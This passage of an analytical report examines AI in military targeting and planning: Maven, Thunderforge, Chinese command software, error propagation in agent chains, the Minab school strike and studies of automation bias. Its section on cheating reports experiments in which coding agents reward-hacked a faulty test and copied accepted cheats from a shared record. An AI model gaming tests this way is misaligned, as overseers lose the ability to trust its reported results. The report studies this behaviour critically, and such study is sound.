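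Maven may use more than one model, since Sankar said that users who build applications choose the models themselves. Two functions in the same chain could therefore run on models from different companies, and one of those models could change while the template around it stayed the same. Sankar also said that the switch had no operational impact. This is consistent with Defense One's description of Claude as an add-on, but equally consistent with Claude having done important work that another model could take over.

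When asked about targeting, Sankar denied that AI picks the targets and called targeting a process. His denial is consistent with everything in the table above, where software nominates and ranks targets and a person selects them.

### Thunderforge's software staff officers

Thunderforge is designed to have AI agents work on one another's results. In March 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's outreach office for technology companies, chose the Californian company Scale AI to lead the project. According to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans*, Scale and Microsoft supply language models and Anduril supplies Lattice, its data-sharing system. The American military headquarters for the Indo-Pacific and Europe were to receive the first tools.

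A war plan requires a lot of routine information, including the readiness of units, the weight a bridge can bear and the stock of spare parts. Staff officers spend hundreds of hours collecting it from computer systems that don't work together. Breaking Defense expects the language models to extract such details from written reports and to draft planning documents for officers to review.

Several agents, each acting as a "digital staff officer", then run separate analyses of a plan in parallel. They criticise it from the viewpoint of different military domains and flag weaknesses that human planners may have missed. The software combines their findings into one view for the planners. Eventually the system is supposed to query internal databases and run military simulations itself, so that an agent could test an idea and use the result in its next step. Indo-Pacific Command tried some of these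 capabilities in June 2025 in a tabletop exercise, a war game played without troops, according to beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, an excerpt from the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum.

Scale promises that the tools will be "always under human oversight". Dan Tadross, who heads its public-sector business, says the design moves the operator from being "in the loop", which he equates with micromanaging a single process, to being "on the loop" and judging the options the system produces. Both terms here refer to planning, not firing. An officer who judges finished options is overseeing the system in Scale's sense, even if no person reads what one agent passes to another. Neither account explains whether planners can see those exchanges.

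Bryce Goodman, who leads the project at the Defense Innovation Unit, admits that a language model might produce a convincing plan that sends a warship through Australia. A planner would catch that error by looking at a map. An out-of-date figure for fuel stocks would be much harder to spot, because the plan's route and timetable would look sensible.

### The order to build an Agent Network

In an AI strategy dated 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, ordered seven "pace-setting projects". One, Agent Network, is to develop and experiment with agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". That range covers every step on Joshi's list and the strike itself. Two other projects are Ender's Foundry, which is to speed up simulation, and Swarm Forge, which is to try out new ways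 of fighting with AI.

"Execution" could mean that an agent writes a strike order for an officer to sign, sends a signed order to the right unit, or issues the order itself. Under the Pentagon's definitions, the first two would be decision support or part of a semi-autonomous weapon, while the third could make the agent part of an autonomous weapon. The published text does not specify an approval point for any of the three, though the strategy also has classified annexes.

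The strategy is much more specific about speed. Units that would use the projects had six months, until 9 July 2026, to give first demonstrations, and officials were to report progress every month. The newest commercial models should reach the forces within 30 days of their public release. Programme managers must document the interfaces of AI systems well enough for another company to connect its software without the original contractor's help, which would make programs easier to connect to one another. The department states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means, roughly, how reliably a model does what people intend.

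In July a team from the Pentagon's AI office that works on GenAI.mil taught sailors at Pearl Harbor to build agents. GenAI.mil, another of the seven projects, gives military and civilian staff access to commercial models. But in September an American official told Vincent that GenAI.mil offered no API access and said, "I can't build agents". An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another. Without it, a person normally has to enter each prompt by hand, as Sun's team apparently did with Ernie. The sailors may have had tools that the official lacked. The official's complaint concerns an office platform and not Maven, which has its own tools for building agents.

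### China's commander in the laboratory

Chinese researchers have built a "virtual commander", software that holds supreme command, presumably with no human commander above it, but only in large computer war games involving every branch of the People's Liberation Army. It belongs to the Joint Operations College of the National Defence University in Shijiazhuang and is modelled on human commanders, including their experience, ways of thinking, personality and flaws. These details come from Chen's South China Morning Post article, *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander*.

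That newspaper misread the paper about Ernie and Spark, so its account deserves some caution, but its claim here is modest. The software stays in the laboratory, and only the Communist Party's Central Military Commission may mobilise the army. Chen adds that drones and robotic dogs at the front are gaining more freedom to move and the power to fire, while people still command at headquarters. The game reverses this arrangement by automating headquarters, as the aircraft-carrier simulation automated the deck commander.

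Language models for military intelligence seem closer to practical use. *Artificial Eyes*, a report by the American security company Recorded Future, draws on Chinese military newspapers, research papers, patents and purchasing records. Researchers from the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science and other institutions adapted Llama, a model from the American company Meta, to analyse publicly available information. They claimed in 2024 that it could also support planning and command decisions. In December of that year, a state-owned defence institute applied for a patent on a broader method, which would train one military model on published information, reports from human sources, intercepted signals, satellite and map data, and technical intelligence so that it could help at every stage of intelligence work.

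Such a model could do several jobs in the same chain, such as selecting reports, summarising them and then advising a commander based on its own summary. But a patent application does not show that anyone built it. Recorded Future judges that the army has likely bought language models for some intelligence work and is likely using one based on DeepSeek, a Chinese model. The judgement about DeepSeek rests on a contractor's claims, and Recorded Future warns that sellers have reason to exaggerate.

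Some Chinese military researchers also have doubts about using these models. The team that adapted Llama thought current models were unsuitable for direct use on open-source intelligence because they invent facts. Other researchers at the academy warned that the limits of ChatGPT-like models could have catastrophic consequences in command systems. A 2023 paper proposed workflows that alternate between human and AI contributions, placing people between the steps of the chain, with a way to trace what the AI had produced. It is unclear how far the army has followed that advice, or whether it has adopted the models at all.

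### In use, under test, announced

Because Maven's links differ so much in how well the evidence supports them, it makes more sense to sort the links than the systems.

| Status | Link | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shown in use | Detection models to Maven's map and weapon ranking | Public demonstrations and officials' statements about Iran |
| Shown in use | Maven to Ukrainian forces, through American officers | Manson's interviews, as Kraus relates them |
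| Shown in use | Language models that assist Maven's users | Michael's statements and press reports |
| Under test | Thunderforge's agents criticising a war plan | Tabletop exercise in June 2025 |
| Under test | Virtual commander to simulated Chinese forces | Chen's account of a peer-reviewed paper |
| Under test | Chinese language models for intelligence, perhaps already in limited use | Research papers and purchasing records |
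| Announced | Agent Network, from planning to strike | Strategy of January 2026, with demonstrations due by July |
| Announced | One Chinese model for all stages of intelligence work | Patent application of December 2024 |

It is unclear whether two of Maven's links are in use. Palantir has published an example of an agent that advises on drone detections, but the example does not show that any unit relied on such an agent in an operation. The only source for the automatic step from damage reports to a new target list is the Arms Control Association's description. If both links are in use, Maven may already contain a machine-to-machine loop that runs until an officer reviews the new list.

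## How errors pass from one machine to the next

In the Chinese simulation of unmanned boats, the commanding model sometimes received a wrong description of the scene. A later program may detect such an error or build on it. If nobody reads the intermediate steps, a chain of programs can treat an old or wrong input as fact, omit the uncertainty attached to a piece of data, give too much weight to machine-written text, or spread one agent's bad behaviour to the others.

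### Small losses over many steps

Suppose each step in a chain has a 0.98 probability of keeping a needed piece of information, such as the fact that the latest photograph of a building is ten years old. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the probability that the information survives ten steps is 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82. For twenty steps it is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67, so about a third of twenty-step runs would lose the photograph's age.

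In practice, the steps are rarely independent. Suppose that half of each step's 2 per cent risk comes from one shared cause, such as a database that all the programs read, and half from separate slips. The shared cause then spoils the whole of one run in a hundred, and each step has its own 1 per cent chance of failing. The probability that the information survives twenty steps is 0.99 × 0.99²⁰, or about 0.81. That is better than the 0.67 for independent steps, but the errors that remain are harder to catch. Two independent checkers that each miss a quarter of all errors will together miss one in sixteen, but if both use the same faulty database, both will miss the errors it causes.

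Good checks greatly improve the result. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) analyses a simple model in which a central hub inspects the work of several agents and detects a fixed share of their independent errors. The same reasoning applies to a chain. If a check after each of the twenty steps catches and repairs three in four errors, the risk per step falls from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and the chance of keeping the information rises from 0.67 to about 0.90. A format check like the one in the convoy example would leave the chance at 0.67, because a sentence can be well formed even when the date is missing.

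### Old inputs and lost doubt

A chain can also pass on false information unchanged. The fuel model in the convoy example assumed that the trucks had fuel for 180 kilometres. If that figure had been a day old, the plan could have been wrong even if every later step was correct.

Software that turns data into words can easily leave out the uncertainty. For example, a vision model might label ten vehicles as rocket launchers, with 60 per cent confidence in each. A template with a blank for the label but none for the confidence would then produce the sentence "There are ten launchers in the area". If the confidence figures are accurate, about four of the ten vehicles are something else. If the errors are also independent, the chance that all ten are launchers is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6 per cent. The next model cannot recover the 60 per cent figure from that sentence, however capable it is.

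Some chains of agents produce more confidence than any agent had at the start. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that estimated a probability one after another. The later agents committed to a confident figure without checking that the earlier ones had found substantial evidence. In another case in the paper, agents criticised one another's answers, and the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. That group had a checking step, but it rewarded agreement.

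### Teams with and without a checker

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of agent team. The researchers, from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on tasks such as financial analysis, web research and planning in the video game Minecraft. They kept the instructions, tools and computing budget the same, so that the main difference was the design of the team. The study covers 260 configurations, 180 of them from its first four sets of tasks.

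In the "independent" design, several agents work separately and a program joins their answers without comparing them. In the "centralized" design, a lead agent hands out the work and cross-checks the results before combining them. In the study's best-known result, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times relative to a single agent, and centralized teams 4.4 times.

Those figures are estimates, based on the run records, of the extra computing work caused by coordination failures. The amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times when measured by failed tasks. On average, a single agent completed 46.6 per cent of the tasks, an independent team 37.0 per cent and a centralized team 46.3 per cent. Adding a lead agent therefore roughly offset the loss from splitting the work. After the researchers controlled for other features of the designs, the amplification factor by itself did not significantly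 predict success.

The breakdown by type of error is more useful. Single agents failed to mention a fact established earlier, as happened in the photograph example, at rates of 15.8 to 25.2 per cent, compared with 8.3 per cent for systems with a lead agent. But a hybrid design, in which agents reported to a leader and also messaged one another, produced more numerical errors than a single agent because rounding mistakes passed from one agent to another.

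Results also depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, where agents could study different documents side by side, central coordination raised the success rate by 80.8 per cent. In Minecraft planning, where each move depends on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 per cent. The six steps from a commander's request to an air tasking order also depend on one another, so Minecraft is probably the closer comparison, though it is very different from a war. But an army could give its agents a larger computing budget than the researchers did, and better models than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which date from 2025.

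In 2025, Cemri and colleagues at Berkeley studied why such systems fail. They collected 1,642 records of runs from seven software frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 types, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in an earlier set of just over 200 records, 42 per cent of the failures were problems of specification, such as unclear roles or tasks, 37 per cent arose between agents, and 21 per cent arose in checking the result. These figures are shares of the failures, so they do not show how often runs fail. They do suggest putting checks in the instructions each agent receives, at the handoffs between agents, and in the rule that decides when the work is finished.

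The Berkeley team concluded that better models would not be enough, because "even organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically" if their structure is bad. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes this passage. Models have improved greatly since the Berkeley team wrote this and surely make fewer mistakes of their own, but they still cannot use a fact that another system has and never passes on.

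That problem gets worse when the agents belong to different organisations. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the agents in the Berkeley records shared a workspace. When each agent instead holds private information for a different owner, failures such as not asking for clarification become more severe, and new ones appear, such as never discovering what another agent can do. Military chains run across agencies, commands and contractors, so they probably resemble this second arrangement more closely.

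### A preference for machine-written text

Language models often have to choose between texts, for example when they rank reports for an officer. Laurito and colleagues tested such choices in *AI-AI Bias* (2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025). They offered models a human-written text and one by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, presenting products or scientific papers. The models mostly chose the machine-written text. The researchers also recorded how often human readers preferred it, because it might simply have been better written.

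If a ranking model has the same preference, it could rank an analyst's blunt note below a smooth summary. But the experiment measured only preference, and preferring an advertisement is very different from accepting a false statement about a building. The experiment also used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models.

Using a different company's model as a checker may not help. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a reanalysis, found that the models all favoured machine-written text, with no detectable extra preference for their own. An earlier paper by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that models acting as judges do favour their own writing, so the question is not fully settled.

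A chain can give machine text too much weight even without such a bias. Suppose a vision model labels a vehicle on a map as a launcher, and another program copies the label into a written report. A language model that receives both the map and the report appears to have two sources that agree, but both repeat a single label drawn from one image.

### How cheating spreads

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Vaid, of Harvard Business School, studied a different kind of contagion, in which agents copy misconduct. The misconduct was reward hacking, which means passing by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six commercial models, and set the design and predictions of each in advance.

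Every agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Its instructions were to avoid tricks to get past the tests, and to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the problem, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

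When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of the single agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record but not the sentence.

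Ninety-four per cent of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Catching the cheat reduced later cheating but did not stop it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always labelled "rejected", still cheated. Agents probably took an "accepted" label as permission, while the code gave them a working method whatever the label.

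Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat than after. When an honest agent pointed out the faulty test in the team chat, 20 per cent of the agents cheated if the cheat had no label, and 82 per cent if the system had already accepted it. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

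Cheating did not always spread. When a fresh agent took over a new problem with only its predecessor's notes, earlier exposure to a cheat made little difference (39 per cent cheated, compared with 32 per cent without it). In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

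Similarly, if software in a targeting system marks a target nomination as "valid" because every field has an entry, a later agent could learn from that example that filling in the fields is enough. Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after the work has passed tests the agents cannot see.

None of these four teams tested a military system. Their agents wrote code, studied company accounts, chose between product descriptions and built things in Minecraft, so their percentages do not measure the error rate in Maven or any other targeting platform. The best-documented failure in a real targeting process involved an old database entry, a much simpler problem than copied cheating.

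### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. US officials said the air strikes began at 9.45 local time, and the provincial governor said the school was hit an hour later. A resident told Amnesty International (2026) that at about 10.00 staff had begun calling parents to collect their children.

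The coordinates came from the Defense Intelligence Agency's outdated database, in which the building still belonged to the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives this account of the Pentagon's preliminary finding, which the New York Times first reported in March. By the day of the strike, the site had looked different for years:

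| Date | Change or record |
|---|---|
| Between 2013 and 2016 | A wall appears between the school and the base |
| By 2017 | Builders have apparently finished the walls and separate entrances |
| 2018 | A satellite image shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings |
| 2019 | An analyst notices the changes and records them in a system with no connection to the main database |
| 28 February 2026 | The main database still lists the site as military |

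The first date comes from Amnesty's study of satellite images. The others come from a Bloomberg investigation, which Erfan summarises in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026). Erfan writes as an opponent of the Trump administration, but attributes the findings to Bloomberg and to officials involved in the Pentagon's review.

The 2019 entry is the most revealing because someone in the US government had the right information seven years before the strike, but that information did not pass from one system to another. Anyone could also have found it elsewhere, since the school had its own website and was active on social media, according to a Reuters investigation that Air Force Times cites.

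### Who should have checked

The Defense Intelligence Agency was responsible for keeping the database up to date. The New York Times (2026) reported that Iran's navy had not been a high priority for the agency, which concentrated more on Iranian missiles, China and North Korea. The agency was also late in moving to a newer target database. According to The Decoder, when Bloomberg asked about this, a spokesperson answered only in general terms about the thoroughness of the agency's analysts.

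Central Command chose to strike, so it had its own duty to verify the target. Erfan reports that cuts ordered by Hegseth had shrunk the command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and that no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, though staff may have prepared many of them beforehand. With Maven's help, staff built and vetted target lists in minutes, a task that had once taken hours.

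Some of the command's staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, and it did not. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". If both accounts are accurate, the staff were relying on a check that Palantir did not believe it had promised, and that may have caught none of these errors.

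### The death toll and the official findings

The Minab prosecutor's final count is 156 dead, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and seven parents. Of the pupils killed, 73 were boys, although many reports call the site a girls' school. In October, Airwars (2026), a British group that tracks civilian casualties, counted at least 157 dead and at least 95 wounded. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to KEYT. Early reports of more than 170 deaths were probably somewhat too high, since the more recent counts by the prosecutor and Airwars nearly agree.

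A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September 2026 that it had "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) states that the mission considered the school building itself the intended target and rejected the idea that a missile meant for the base had gone astray. This is compatible with a database error, because the missiles could have hit exactly the building the database listed. The mission found that the school was "clearly identifiable" and that the failure to update the data "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department replied that it did not consider the report credible.

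The Pentagon has been slower. Egypt Independent reports that, according to members of Congress, a general from outside Central Command submitted an initial report in April and the command then held on to it. On 15 October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect publication before the midterm elections of 3 November. According to Crust News, the report had been almost complete for months and blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and overreliance on AI.

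### Whether AI was to blame

As of mid-October, no public official finding establishes that AI played a role in the strike. The strongest evidence that it did comes from Bloomberg, which described the unpublished Pentagon report and had earlier reported that Maven recommended the school as a target. In March, however, people familiar with the matter blamed humans in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. According to the article, AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the compound in Minab was a fixed site that the military had known about for years.

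These accounts may all be true. A program that sorts entries in a database can recommend a building even if no model has examined a picture of it. If that happened here, the software quickly passed on a human error and failed to catch it. The New York Times reported that investigators had looked into whether AI models were at fault. Nobody has published evidence that Claude handled the entry for the school.

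The writer Kevin Baker argues that blaming the chatbot misses the cause. The dates support him, since the wall was built and the analyst's correction went astray years before Palantir brought Claude to classified networks in late 2024. If Central Command had switched Claude off that morning, the false entry would still have been in the database, and officers working from a printed list could have sent the missiles to the same building. If the entry had been correct, they would have had no military target there.

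His argument is weaker as a defence of the whole process. Software let staff prepare targets at a pace that left little time to look up the school's website, and some of them apparently trusted that software to detect what they no longer had time to look for. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts now want targets to be compared automatically with public services such as Google Maps, with any anomalies passed to a person. This check would at least use information from outside the military's own database, but the anomalies would have to reach someone with the time and authority to take a building off the list.

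## What a human reviewer can catch

An approval point blocks a wrong target only if the reviewer notices the error and can act on it. That depends on what the reviewer sees, how long they have, what else they can consult and what happens if they refuse. An officer who glances at a label for ten seconds and one who spends half an hour comparing old and new satellite images are both in the loop, but they will not catch the same errors.

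### Seconds per target

If k reviewers divide N targets equally and work for a time T, each target gets kT/N of one person's attention. For the roughly 1,000 targets of the first 24 hours in Iran, one reviewer working without a break would have had about 86 seconds per target. Spending thirty minutes on each would take 500 hours, which would require 21 reviewers working for all 24 hours, or 63 working eight-hour shifts.

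This does not measure what happened, because staff may have vetted many of the targets long before the war and it is unclear how many people took part. But early vetting cannot account for later changes, and the school in Minab had changed since the military listed the site.

The average pace over the whole campaign was slower, at about 340 targets a day. Eight reviewers on duty at any hour could have given each target half an hour, and eight is a small staff for a command fighting a war. A shortage of review time therefore depends partly on how many people commanders decide to assign, though qualified reviewers may be scarce and targets tend to arrive in bursts.

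Adding reviewers stops working when software produces thousands of options. In a US Air Force test in 2025, two companies' programs each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, according to the Department of War. A person reading one company's output in that hour would have had less than 0.6 seconds for each solution. In practice, another program has to choose the few solutions a person sees.

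### How many errors get through

A reviewer approves N × e × (1 − c) wrong targets, where N is the number of targets the system nominates, e is the share of those nominations that are wrong, and c is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches. If a system nominates 1,000 targets and 10 per cent are wrong, a reviewer who catches half of the errors approves 50 wrong targets, while one who catches 5 per cent approves 95.

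A useful reviewer rejects a larger share of wrong targets than of correct ones, so a high catch rate alone does not show that a reviewer is useful. Given 900 correct targets and 100 wrong ones, someone who decided by tossing a coin would on average reject half of each, and a tenth of the approved targets would still be wrong. Several experiments on this subject measure only how often people resist a machine's advice, not whether they resist wrong advice more often than correct advice.

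The catch rate is the share of errors that leave a sign the reviewer can see, multiplied by the chance that the reviewer notices the sign. Suppose a screen shows a building's label, coordinates and description, all from one database. If the database is out of date, the three items still agree with one another, so the reviewer sees no sign of the error. If one error in ten leaves a visible sign and the reviewer notices half of the signs, the catch rate is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 per cent.

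More time can improve only the second number. Even with unlimited time and perfect attention, this reviewer would catch only 10 of the 100 wrong targets. A recent photograph from another source, or a call to someone who knows the town, could expose errors that don't appear on the screen.

Knowledge from outside the system can also help a reviewer catch errors. In *Human-in-the-loop Dilemmas*, Sharma recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be a malfunction. Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would involve many more missiles than the five on his display, and ground radar had not confirmed them. If his only task had been to check that the display was working normally, he would have had much less reason to doubt the warning.

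Knowing what a system is bad at also helps a reviewer catch its mistakes. Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026) gives the example of software that cannot tell a fighter carrying a weapon from a civilian carrying a shovel. A reviewer who sees only the word "combatant" has no particular reason to look at the person's hands unless they know about this weakness.

Some errors never reach the reviewer. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes between a commander who sees several plausible targets but gives too much weight to the one the software recommends, and a commander whose options the software narrowed before anyone knew there was a choice. Training people to be sceptical may help in the first case, but in the second the commander can reject every option on the list without learning what the software left out.

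### Too much trust and too little

People can trust a machine too much or too little. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking automation bias. In 2003, errors in the automated tracking and identification of the Patriot, an American air-defence missile, contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The crews' established practice was to default to the automated settings. The tendency to reject a machine's output in favour of one's own judgement, even when the machine is more reliable, is called algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output.

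*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on the subject. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds and could see only part of the aircraft. In most of these rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

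People with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice. The estimated chance was 20 per cent for those with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. These differences are modest, and the figures include changes from wrong answers to right ones. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, when guessing would have produced 2.5, so it was not unreasonable for them to take advice.

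*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found a much larger effect. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with either an enemy or a civilian symbol. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to say from memory whether it showed enemies or civilians. A robot gave a random opinion, after which the participants identified the target again and decided whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded them that a mistake could kill children.

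| | 135 people in a laboratory | 423 people online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The talking humanoid robot had introduced itself as fallible, but people still changed their answers in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with it. When a plain machine gave its verdict in a text box, people changed their answers in 65.1 per cent of disagreements. Because the machine was nearly as persuasive without a face or a voice, the result is more relevant to targeting screens, which normally have no face.

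Holbrook's team did not try to copy real targeting procedures, and the participants were not soldiers. They rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, and if it had been, deferring to it would have improved their results. But nobody told them during the mission which answers had been right. Military reviewers can be in a similar position, because they may not learn for months, if ever, that a target was wrong.

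### What soldiers and cadets did

Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age who had attended university. Across all trials in the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets changed their answer to follow wrong AI advice 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9.0 per cent. Among only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjustment for age, sex, knowledge of AI and skill at the task.

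The cadets were also right to consider how thoroughly an adviser had been tested. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one still in training, whether the adviser was a human or an AI. The public barely distinguished between the two descriptions.

The study's figures on aversion are less convincing. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. But the number of cadet trials in this count, 516, almost matches the number of easy rounds with AI advice (236 cadets, five easy rounds each, 44 per cent of them with an AI). The count therefore seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. If so, aversion was much less common than reported.

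*Black Box Warfare* (Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026) describes a larger study that used a replica of a real targeting system with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to Shereshevsky's summary in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if many civilians might die. The researchers found no automation bias. Giving participants more detailed information removed the difference between the two sources.

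This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers approve whatever a computer proposes. But it shows only that participants trusted the software less than they trusted people, and they could still have trusted both too much. Lower approval also doesn't show that they caught more errors, as the coin-tossing reviewer illustrates. Reviewers' own attitudes may matter too. A reader who summarised the paper's tables in a comment under *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) noted that participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes.

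In an Australian experiment, neither correct nor incorrect AI advice had a detectable effect on trainee officers' decisions about whether to shoot. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports that 81 trainees were asked to protect a patrol with a remote-controlled gun. Each watched 12 video clips in which a stranger appeared, sometimes with a rifle or another gun and sometimes with a phone or camera, and decided whether to shoot. Labels like those of vision software were correct in some clips, wrong in others and absent from the rest. The trainees seemed to rely on their own eyes, though an experiment with only 81 people could have missed a small effect.

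This result probably differs from Holbrook's largely because of what people could see. The Australian trainees could watch the stranger's hands, and the cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide. Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a symbol that had vanished. A reviewer watching live drone video to decide whether a vehicle is a truck or a launcher is in roughly the trainees' position. But the video may not show who uses a building, and then the reviewer depends on what the system supplies.

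Advice can also shift judgements that have no correct answer. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. After the adviser recommended the fewest deaths overall, which meant sacrificing civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their choice. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again. The robot influenced the cadets as much as the human did. The study had no group that answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. Still, proportionality requires this kind of judgement, and a recommendation just before the decision may affect it.

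Each of these experiments paired one person with one adviser, and except in the Israeli study, the military participants were cadets or trainee officers. Paul Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges for *AI, Trust, and the War-Room* (2025) about what makes them trust AI in strategic decisions, but he did not test whether they catch its errors. It remains unclear what an experienced officer does late in a long shift when several programs in a chain appear to agree.

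### Lavender's twenty seconds

The best-known claims about hasty approval concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call reported on a system called Lavender, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. They also said that early in the war reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

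The Israeli military denied this, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The NZ Herald later reported that Lavender does make such predictions, using a percentage score for how likely a person is to belong to a militant group. It also reported that some officers had worried for years that the technology's speed was concealing flaws, and that reports to senior leaders did not indicate how the intelligence had been derived.

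Kahn and colleagues think the account that reviewers approved targets within seconds is probably incorrect. Citing a Washington Post investigation, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders chose to accept. That would make the commanders responsible, but it would not necessarily make the reviewers' work easier. If a commander accepts lower scores, the list (N) gets longer and the share of errors in it (e) probably rises.

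If the officers' figures are right, the reported check would have caught very little. Ten per cent of the 37,000 people on the list is 3,700. A civilian man whom the system had confused with a militant would pass a check that the target was a man. Checking all 37,000 people would take about 206 hours at twenty seconds each, or 18,500 hours at half an hour each. These totals are upper limits, because not everyone on the list became an approved target.

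The Gospel, a related Israeli system, recommends buildings and other structures as targets. According to Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive*, a former Israeli chief of staff said that one of the military's AI systems could generate around 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 a year before. At about 730 times as many targets, a team that used to spend a 40-hour week on each one would have a little over three minutes for each if it kept the same hours and had to review them all.

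Shereshevsky worries more about correct targets than about wrong ones. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armies have often held back, partly because they could not find or strike everything. A system that finds many more lawful targets weakens this restraint. A reviewer who considered each target separately and made no mistakes could approve them all, and the result could be far greater destruction. Shereshevsky presents this as theory and leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would have destroyed much less without such systems.

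### When the machine plans better

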